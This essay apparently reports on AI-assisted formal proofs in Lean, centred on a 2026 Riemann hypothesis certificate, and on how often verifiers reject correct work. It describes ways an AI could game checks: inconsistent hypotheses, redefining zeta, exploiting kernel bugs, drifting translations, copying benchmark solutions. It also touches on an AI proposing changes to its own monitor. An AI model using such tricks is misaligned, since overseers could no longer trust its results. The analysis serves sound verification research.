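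How much readable reasoning to demand on top of this depends on what the argument is for. Kim only needs to know whether the Hodge theorem is true, so once a reliable verifier has accepted the proof, the motives of the system that proved it don't matter to his number theory. But if the same system proposes a change to the software that monitors it, whoever approves the change should want to know why the system proposed it, even if there is a proof that the new code meets its specification.

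## Readable arguments and machine-checked certificates

A certificate is a proof or other object, such as a proof written in Lean, that a program can check mechanically. If Kim had one for the Hodge theorem, he could use the theorem with little risk of building on a mistake. But he still wouldn't know why the theorem is true, and he might need that to prove the next one. In the autumn of 2026 mathematicians had to decide how much this lack of understanding matters, because the most famous new proof came only as a certificate.

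### What readers get from a proof

In 2009 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argued that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable. A proof is transferable if an expert can be convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps in the text, without trusting the author. Easwaran used the idea to explain why mathematicians refuse to count some arguments as proofs even when the arguments are almost certainly right.

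One such argument uses a test for prime numbers. To test an odd number, a mathematician picks a random smaller number, called the base, and does a short calculation with it. A prime passes with every base, but a number that isn't prime passes with at most a quarter of them, so its chance of passing with 20 random bases is below one in a trillion.

But a paper that lists 20 successful bases won't convince a careful reader, who can't tell from the page whether the author chose them at random. The number 2,047 is 23 × 89, yet it passes the test with 242 of the 2,046 possible bases. An author who wanted 2,047 to look prime could list 20 of those.

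Anyone can rerun the checker on a formal proof, so nobody has to trust whoever produced the file. But the expert then relies on the checker instead of following the steps as they would in a readable proof.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko held that proofs should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look over and understand the whole argument. In 1979 he pointed out that nobody could do this with the proof of the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken had reduced the theorem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check them. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on a kind of experiment. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005, which removed most of the doubt about the programs but made the argument no easier to survey.

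Mathematicians also read proofs for ideas. Birch developed Heegner points after studying Heegner's paper. A certificate that exactly nine imaginary quadratic fields have class number one would not have given him the idea.

### Proof as a social process

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which other mathematicians read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use it in their own work. The three were attacking a plan to prove computer programs correct by machine. They expected these proofs to be too long and dull for anyone to read, so the proofs would never go through that process.

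Their description fits famous theorems much better than ordinary ones. The 1979 paper itself cites Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other people ignored.

DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in November 2026, in their reply to OpenAI's October release. They begin with the specification problem, which is that a checker can't verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so it fits. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has 16, 24 and 12, which gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians needed about a century to settle which solids the formula covers, and a formal proof written before then might have been flawless but about the wrong solids.

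Machine-checked certificates also raise an infinite regress. A checker is a program that runs on other programs, and someone has to check those too. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions, could secretly add instructions that nobody would find by inspecting only the readable code.

Their last objection is that even if the statement is right and the checker works, a certificate conveys only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and a student can't learn a technique from it.

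Even so, a verifier's verdict that a proof is correct can be very useful on its own. A certificate for the Riemann hypothesis would remove the unproved condition from von Koch's theorem and many others, whether or not anyone understood the proof.

DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems. That prediction was already out of date, because Anthropic had published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in early September. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 13 million lines of Lean. The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis followed in the same month as DeMillo and Lipton's paper.

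### The Kepler conjecture

Referees had already faced a proof too large for them to check in full, that of the Kepler conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998 with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It combined about 300 pages of text with about three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

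The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof. After about four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. But they could not certify all of it and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway, so the referees' doubts did not lead to a false rejection.

Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to write out the entire proof for proof assistants. He and about twenty collaborators finished it in 2014. The proof assistants checked the part that had exhausted the referees, and people only had to check whether a few lines of formal text correctly stated the Kepler conjecture.

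One reader found a problem there. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe an objection that Scharf published in 2017. According to Flyspeck's theorem, for every packing of spheres there is a constant c such that the density inside a ball of radius r is at most

π/√18 + c/r.

Scharf thought the theorem should give one constant for all packings, but Flyspeck allows a different one for each. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", and no checker would flag the change. It does little harm here, because for any single packing c/r shrinks to zero as r grows, so the density over all of space still can't exceed π/√18. The weaker version only loses the guarantee that all packings approach the limit at a common rate.

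### Alpöge's release

Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. On 20 November 2026 he released the proof's 17 million lines of Lean code, in 175,187 files, with a four-page note. He wrote in the note that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint, 2026). He had been working on the proof in earnest since 6 October, according to Head Topics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

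Most of Lean's software helps people and AI systems construct proofs. A small part, called the kernel, checks the finished proof against a fixed set of logical rules, so a mistake elsewhere in the software should not cause it to accept an invalid proof. Authors can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and they can add their own axioms. Lean tracks both, so a checker can list every assumption a theorem depends on.

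By chance, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published a guide to such releases eight days earlier. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the four questions that Buzzard recommends asking about any Lean code written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
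4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

On 21 November the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, jointly certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. Their checks covered all four questions.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

This part needs human readers, and for the Riemann hypothesis their job was easy. Mathlib already contained a definition called RiemannHypothesis, which states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even integers are the obvious zeros, which Riemann's conjecture leaves out. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and assigns one by convention, so the definition excludes that point as a precaution.

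A reader also has to be sure that Lean's zeta function is the usual one. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who accepts these theorems doesn't need to study the definition.

It also helps that other people wrote the statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it twenty months before Alpöge's release, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit his argument. Head Topics reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, later tested whether he could use the result to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. Such a test can expose a definition that looks right but makes the theorem trivial.

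### Does the code compile, and does it prove the theorem?

According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors, as did dozens of other people. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that someone also rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection, and that the resulting proof file, of more than 61.5 billion bytes, was identical to the original. The five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

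Code can compile and still prove something other than what its author claims. Rute (2025) warned on a Lean discussion forum in December that an AI system might place inconsistent variables in front of a theorem. For example, a theorem about every whole number greater than 3 and less than 2 is true whatever its conclusion is, because there are no such numbers. Someone could also quietly redefine the zeta function somewhere in 17 million lines of code, choosing a function for which the Riemann hypothesis is obvious.

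Lean released a program called comparator in June 2026 to catch tricks like these. The user supplies a trusted copy of the statement, and comparator tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement, with every definition behind it unchanged. Both comparator and a second, independent tool found that Alpöge's code proved Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis.

The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also covered a generalised form for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, but not for the wider families that number theorists study. Miller's 1976 primality test assumes this generalised form, so if the theorem holds, the test no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

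### Does the proof exploit a bug?

Several bugs found in Lean in the summer of 2026 show why Buzzard included this question. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or replace it with 3n + 1 when it is an odd number n, you eventually reach 1. According to an account by Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar's proof relied on an error in how the kernel handled one type of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

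DeMillo and Lipton add that nanoda, an independently written checker, missed the same kind of error. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another Lean bug that made a tiny fake proof of the theorem look verified. Two checkers that agree can therefore both be wrong, especially if their programmers worked from the same design.

Nanoda also accepted Alpöge's proof, in about 28 minutes. After the events of the summer, the evidence from con-leche and con-ron was more persuasive because, according to the joint statement, both checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO credits nanoda with this guarantee, but the joint statement is closer to the source. The checkers also worked from an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could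 interfere with them.

DeMillo and Lipton's regress doesn't end here, because someone has to check the proofs about con-leche and con-ron, and every program depends on hardware. But as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out, the Riemann proof could now be wrong only if all of the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Those bugs would also all have to let through the same false step. This is stronger assurance than Hales's referees could give after four years of work on a far shorter proof.

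According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its million-dollar prize for a proof. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The last requirement is close to DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's view that a theorem is established when mathematicians come to accept it.

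### Proofs that people have digested

Terence Tao of UCLA sorts AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, meaning how far people have worked the argument into a form others can follow. Torres reports that Tao ranked three results this way on the day of Alpöge's release. The most digested was a claimed proof that a smooth flow of an idealised fluid can develop a singularity, where the equations break down, and people could read it in the usual way. Next was a claimed proof of a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which was readable but incomplete. Alpöge's proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

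A reader can infer little about how likely a proof is to be correct from how well people understand it. Of these three proofs, the one that nobody understood had passed the most demanding checks within a day. ENTER.CO reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but noted that no human understood it yet.

A fourth proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, appeared that day. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft a year earlier than planned. The draft also contains a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on it. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil updated his announcement to say that readers using AI models had found problems. Masullo considers the manuscript far from ready, according to thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the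 Riemann Hypothesis*.

A reader who declined to accept Masullo's draft in November was right to do so, but rejecting it altogether could still be a false rejection. De Branges's manuscript contained mistakes too. The answer depends on whether a specialist can repair Masullo's argument and keep its main idea, which nobody had established either way by early December. Ordinary prose made the draft easier to start reading, but readers did not reach a quick verdict on its 940 pages.

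People can understand a result quickly when the argument is short enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five mathematicians posted a shorter version the same day, after checking it themselves. Kallel and El Louadi report that the result entered the literature within weeks.

Writing a formal proof can also help people understand an argument. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for help checking one of his own proofs, which he did not fully trust. Johan Commelin, who led the work, worried that nobody would care because everyone would assume Scholze had already proved the theorem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021). Commelin's team confirmed the proof and simplified it along the way. Lean (2026)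 quotes Scholze describing the program as an assistant "in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

AI agents have produced similar improvements. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, used agents to formalise an important published theorem about quantum provers. The work took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines of Lean. It corrected several faulty conditions and error bounds that human readers had accepted in the published proof, and strengthened the main theorem.

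### When the certificate belongs to a different proof

Hansen's team found that the written proof and the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release of 8 September do not correspond. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* how such a mismatch can arise even when Lean accepts the code.

Their simplest example comes from school algebra. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a wrong proof of this and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the file, even though the argument the model had been asked to translate was wrong.

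An AI system that keeps revising its translation of a proof until Lean accepts it will tend to depart from the written argument. If the written proof contains a mistake, a faithful translation can never pass, so the system has to find another argument.

In the Navier–Stokes release, Bastounis and colleagues closely compared how the written proof and the Lean code handle two steps. The first step estimates how large a certain function and its derivatives can be. In the written proof, this estimate needs information about four more derivatives than it controls, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five more. The second step bounds an effect of the fluid's pressure, and the Lean proof obtains a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two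 distinct proofs.

The Lean proof doesn't depend on the paper, so someone who wants only the final theorem can ignore the difference between the two. The difference matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse part of the argument. If she builds on the paper's four-derivative estimate, she is relying on a claim that Lean never checked. She would have to verify it herself or use the weaker estimate from the code.

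Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate faithfully in every case, because interpreting some mathematical phrases requires answering an undecidable question. Their argument doesn't show that the errors in any particular paper are hard to find. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies, it pointed out each one in about three minutes.

Sometimes a certificate covers only part of a paper, and a careful author says which part. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) lists which lemmas are proved in Lean and which important steps are only assumed in the code. A reader told only that the paper was "checked in Lean" would trust it far too much.

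### Statements that only specialists can check

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one short sentence using definitions already in Mathlib. Other theorems take far more to state. Kallel and El Louadi measured the files for ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs on 1 August 2026. The proofs filled about 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that a person would have to read filled only about 56 kilobytes. But those statements contained 218 new definitions, either in place of ones available in Mathlib or for concepts that Mathlib lacked.

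One of the ten results is a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about infinite groups. Its statement is 223 lines long and includes 22 new definitions. Checking it would require a specialist in the subject who reads Lean fluently and has several days to spare. OpenAI's files list the results as "agent-reviewed", which Kallel and El Louadi take to mean that no human expert had checked the statements.

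Within a day of the release, a critic claimed that the groups in the Connes proof lacked a property that the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI disputed this, and others found an apparent error in the critique, which seemed to be machine-generated. The dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi take no side, but they report that the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If they are right and the checkers work, the groups in the Lean file have the property. The critic could still be right about a written version of the argument, and one of the other definitions could be faulty.

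Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can ever check whether a formal statement matches an informal question, because the program would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would then have to check that version. They are right that the process has to end with a person's judgement. That judgement can be very secure when the statement is short, many people have read it, and the definitions have already produced hundreds of familiar theorems, but it is much less secure when the only reader was another AI system.

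### Claims with no formal statement

Many of the claims that overseers care about have no formal statement. The philosopher James Fetzer pointed out in 1988 that a proof about a computer program can't guarantee what a physical machine will do when it runs the program. Similarly, a Lean proof could verify the statistical calculation behind a claim that a drug lowers blood pressure, but the proof would have the measurements as assumptions, and checking it couldn't reveal that half the patients had stopped taking their pills.

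The same goes for software meant to keep an AI system under control. A proof might show that a filter blocks every message on a list of forbidden ones, but people would still have to decide whether the list is long enough. Debate, which relies on human judgement of small claims, is one attempt to handle such questions, but it has the problems with fragile arguments that Barnes and Christiano found.

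### The reception of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts. By DeMillo and Lipton's count they dealt with 372 problems, since many problems had more than one manuscript. Quanta Magazine, as Torres summarises it, gives 377 results, a difference too small to matter here. OpenAI reported that Lean had verified 162 of the manuscripts. The other 560, or 78%, had no certificate, whereas all ten of the August results came with Lean proofs.

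Even the 162 should be treated with some caution. Buzzard noted on 12 November that many of the October results had not yet been tested for altered statements and kernel bugs. For these papers, "verified in Lean" may have meant only that the code compiled.

The clearest evidence for the sceptics is the preprint whose argument was found to fail, because of a sign error, a day after the release. DeMillo and Lipton say that OpenAI also revised several manuscripts. A revision may keep the same idea and correct a small mistake, so it doesn't show that rejecting the first version outright would have been correct.

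A senior mathematician would have rejected the paper for its prose, but nobody has settled whether it is correct. Before AI, bad writing was at least some evidence of bad mathematics. Tao explains in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician also used to be a terrible writer who emphasised the wrong things, and that AI has "broken that signal". He was worried about wrong arguments that read well. The October papers suggest that bad writing may no longer be a reliable sign of bad mathematics either, because a system that writes badly for human readers can still produce valid proofs.

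It also remains undecided whether GPT-5.6 Sol correctly described one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination." A language model's verdict is weak evidence without an identified false step, and measuring how often such graders reject correct work requires systematic tests.

DeMillo and Lipton dismissed the whole collection as noise. Kim's experience counts against that if the Hodge theorem is correct. But it may still turn out to be right as a prediction of how mathematicians would spend their time. Most of the 560 papers without certificates will probably get no careful reading, so any correct ones will in effect have been rejected.

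There seems to be no documented case yet of a rejected October manuscript that later proved correct. This is only weak evidence that the rejections were sound, because two months is short compared with the fifteen years before Heegner's paper was accepted, and few people return to a manuscript they have discarded.

### What a proof assistant accepts and rejects

A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules to every step, however unfamiliar the ideas, clumsy the prose or poor the author's record. If someone had written Heegner's and de Branges's arguments in Lean, with any small gaps filled, nobody would have needed to decide whether to trust Heegner, an obscure private scholar writing in German, or de Branges, who had announced false results before.

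Alpöge's note describes a step that might have stopped a human reader. His argument chains together many theta lifts, a known technique for carrying a function from one highly symmetric setting to another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Chains of that length were apparently unfamiliar, but the kernel accepted the resulting proof like any other.

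On the other hand, an overseer who relied only on a proof assistant would have to reject every argument that nobody had yet written in its language, including Heegner's paper, Masullo's draft and the pupil's cancelled sixes. The overseer would also have to reject arguments that need definitions nobody has invented yet, as Dirac's did in 1930.

When the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof, that is very strong evidence that the formal theorem is true. A failed check is hard to interpret. Lean reports an error when a step is false, but also when the author has skipped a reason that any specialist could supply, or when the library lacks a well-known theorem, so the failure may show only that the translation into Lean is unfinished.

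Translating human proofs into machine-checked certificates is becoming much faster. Flyspeck took Hales and his collaborators eleven years, while Claude's agents finished Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Buzzard had a five-year grant to do the same with human volunteers. The Next Web reports that he compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But it does show that an author with enough computing power can now turn a long, difficult human proof into a certificate within weeks.

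Some authors have begun to require a machine-checked certificate for their own results. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University held back a result about fluids in September because Lean had not finished verifying it, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. The post also describes mathematicians using Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before they have written a readable account. For people with access to the best AI models, the demand for a certificate may now cause only a short delay, but someone who works without AI, as Masullo did, could still wait years to meet it.

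## How often automatic verifiers reject correct work

Most of the reasoning that AI systems produce is never checked by a proof assistant. During training and testing, developers instead use verifiers that are easier to run: programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, software tests that run a piece of code, and language models that grade written proofs. The measured rates at which these verifiers reject correct work range from under 1% to more than half. Where researchers have traced the causes, most involve format, wording or level of detail. There is much less evidence about how often verifiers reject correct work because its ideas are unfamiliar.

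### Right answers in the wrong format

The simplest verifier extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key by fixed rules. It can reject a correct answer just because it is written as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used checker, Prime Verifier, on more than 250,000 maths problems. They had a language model answer each problem four times, collected 226,000 answers that the checker had rejected, and asked two other models to judge them again. Both models considered 87,000 of these answers (38.5%) correct. The researchers then reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models about only one.

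The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, although Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that over 38% of the model's responses suffered from this error. The false rejection rate is the share of all correct answers that the checker rejected. If the model gave about a million answers and nearly all the accepted ones were right, the checker rejected 87,000 of roughly 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%.

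*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors by verifiers used in training. In one study, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones. In another, rule-based checkers rejected on average 7% to 14% of correct maths answers, but 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. Acceptance rates also vary widely with a checker's settings. Four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key.

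The most common cause of false rejection in the *TinyV* data was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as writing an interval as a pair of inequalities. These causes are unrelated to the reasoning, which an answer checker never reads. If a model reached the right number with Heaviside's operators, or with an entirely new method, the checker would treat the answer like any other. It would also accept the answer of the pupil who simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, because 1/4 is correct. These studies are good evidence that strict verifiers reject a lot of correct work, but not that they are biased against unfamiliar ideas.

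### Tests that reject working programs

Software tests should be less likely to reject correct work, because a good test checks only what every correct program must do. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) built a training method on this idea in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They treat a program that fails a test as certainly wrong, but they don't take passing as proof that a program is correct.

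That only works if the tests check nothing beyond what the task requires. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for some time a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems. At least 59.4%, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

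OpenAI picked the 138 problems because models often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. If none of the other 362 problems had this flaw, it would still affect 16% of the set. Both percentages count problems with faulty tests rather than rejected solutions, so neither is a false rejection rate. A faulty test may reject anywhere from a few correct programs to nearly all of them.

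OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes how the company encouraged developers to switch to a harder set of tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that set too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the flawed tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, so only some of them produce false rejections. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because the instructions were ambiguous or the tests too narrow. Some tests required part of the program to have the exact name the original programmers gave it, which a solver could only guess or remember.

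The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI considered only about 70% of the tasks sound, so the models must have passed some of the flawed ones. They may have copied solutions from the projects' own histories, as Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had found some models doing. An overly narrow test can therefore fail a model that solves the task independently and pass one that has seen the original solution.

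### AI graders of written proofs

An answer key can't show whether a written proof is valid, so developers also use language models as graders. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems to grade. Experts had already labelled the proofs, distinguishing fatal errors from slips that a minor correction could fix. This is close to judging whether a specialist could repair the argument while keeping its main idea.

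| Grader | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |

All eleven models accepted invalid proofs at a higher rate than they rejected valid ones. Both rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary collection of proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed the proofs that were easy for an AI grader to judge. All the models predate GPT-6 Astra, so newer graders may do better.

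GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as real errors. Heegner's critics similarly mistook his reliance on Weber's textbook for a gap.

On a smaller set of 91 proofs of doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 rejected 47% of the valid ones, though it was the best of the eleven models at solving those problems itself. Better provers caught more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). With only eleven models and 91 proofs, the second correlation could easily be a coincidence. If it is real, replacing a grader with a more capable model may not reduce false rejections.

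The difficulty of the problem may matter more than the choice of grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model, grading without an answer key, rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter.

A grader's training examples also affect how often it rejects valid proofs. Kong and colleagues trained their own grader, and when they added expert-labelled proofs, most of which were invalid, the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 66% to 57%. They then had the original models repair flawed proofs along the lines the experts suggested, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that other models judged valid. The share rose to 81%. These percentages come from only 94 test proofs, but the changes are large and in the expected direction, since a grader trained mostly on invalid proofs learns to reject.

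A verifier can also avoid false rejections by rarely rejecting anything. Xu, He and colleagues asked two small models to look for specific errors in solutions to olympiad problems. About 96% to 97% of the models' rejections were justified, and judging from the published figures, they rejected fewer than one in a hundred correct solutions. But they caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, so passing their check was weak evidence that a solution was correct.

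### Missing follow-up and wrong labels

Measuring a false rejection rate requires checking which rejected arguments were correct, and people seldom do this. *TinyV* rechecked 226,000 rejected answers with little effort because an answer key was available. The 560 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October without certificates have no such key, and a specialist might need days to check each one.

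Researchers therefore usually rely on proofs that experts have labelled, but experts make mistakes too. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found many of these mistakes while testing a stricter grading method, in which a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, this method raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%. The model's apparent false rejection rate rose from 8% to 15%.

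Huang and colleagues then read 50 proofs that the human graders had marked correct and that GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro had rejected. In 27 of them, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. In 15 the objection was to something minor, and in 8 it was nonsense. A weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave nonsensical objections in 18 of the 20 cases they read.

Wrong labels explain 27 of the stronger models' 50 apparent false rejections, including 9 of GPT-5's 20. The other 23 still look like false rejections, because a minor error that an author can easily fix doesn't make a proof incorrect. The researchers were also judging their own method, and someone else might have sorted some cases differently.

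The correction can still be large. Half of the GPT-5-mini cases they read were labelling errors. If the same is true of all its apparent false rejections, then of every 100 proofs marked correct, it rejected 15, of which 7.5 were really invalid. Its false rejection rate would then be 7.5 out of 92.5, or about 8%, instead of 15%. Kong and colleagues took their experts' labels as the truth, so some of the 94 GPT-5.5 verdicts they counted as overly strict may also have been right.

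### Testing for a bias against unfamiliar work

A direct test of this bias must vary how familiar an argument is without changing whether it is correct. The proof-grading studies above were not designed to do this. Kong and colleagues, for example, classified rejected proofs by the grader's objection, so their results don't show whether a valid proof was more likely to be rejected if its method was unusual.

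Psychologists have come closer to measuring false rejection by human reviewers. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against versions whose results contradicted their theoretical views. Because the procedures were identical, differences in method can't explain this bias.

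In a larger experiment, published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues had 142 researchers score 15 proposals for medical research. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. But no one knew which proposals would have worked, and novel research fails often enough that the lower scores may have been fair.

In 2024, Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that language models used as graders gave higher marks than human raters did to text the models could easily predict, even text they had not written. Predictability is a reasonable stand-in for familiarity, but the texts were chatbot replies, and a predictable reply to an everyday question may well be good.

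Proof assistants now make a better experiment possible. A researcher could collect theorems that each have a standard and an unusual proof certified in Lean, write up both proofs at the same length and level of detail, and give them to the same graders. The written proofs would almost certainly be correct, provided someone checked that each matched its Lean code. Any difference in acceptance rates between the standard and unusual proofs would directly measure the bias.

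### The cost of stacking checks

Overseers who worry about accepting mistakes often add more checks. If five independent checks each reject 5% of correct proofs, and any one of them can veto a proof, then a correct proof passes all five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The process therefore rejects about 23% of correct proofs.

With a majority vote instead, the five checks would reject only about 0.1% of correct proofs. But if each check catches 60% of invalid proofs, a majority vote would catch only 68% of them, compared with 99% when any single check can veto a proof. Huang and colleagues found in experiments that majority voting made almost no difference, while a veto improved results steadily as they added checks.

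Repeated checks by the same model are far from independent. The final grader that Kong and colleagues built checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight runs accept it. A single run accepted 81.4% of valid proofs. Eight independent runs would have accepted only about 19% of them, but the grader accepted 79.4%. For the same reason, the extra runs reduced the share of invalid proofs accepted only from 23% to 15%, whereas independent runs would have rejected practically all of them.

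Different models also make the same mistakes. According to a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a panel of nine leading AI judges was worth about two independent votes. An overseer therefore can't tell how many correct proofs a series of checks will reject by counting the checks. Repeating one grader rejects few extra correct proofs but adds little protection, while combining very different verifiers adds much more protection but can reject many more correct proofs.

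Unfamiliar arguments would be rejected most often if proofs had to pass several different verifiers. If a correct but unfamiliar proof has a 40% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it has about a 1% chance of passing them all.

### When the verdict is the reward

A false rejection by a journal affects one paper, but in reinforcement learning it also changes what the model will produce next. The model attempts a problem several times, the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

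A common version of this training compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and the verifier rejects one of them because of its format. The average reward is 1/8. The accepted attempt is 7/8 above average, so the model becomes more likely to write something like it. The rejected one is 1/8 below average, the same as the six wrong attempts, so the model becomes less likely to repeat it. If the verifier rejects the only correct attempt in a group, all eight get 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

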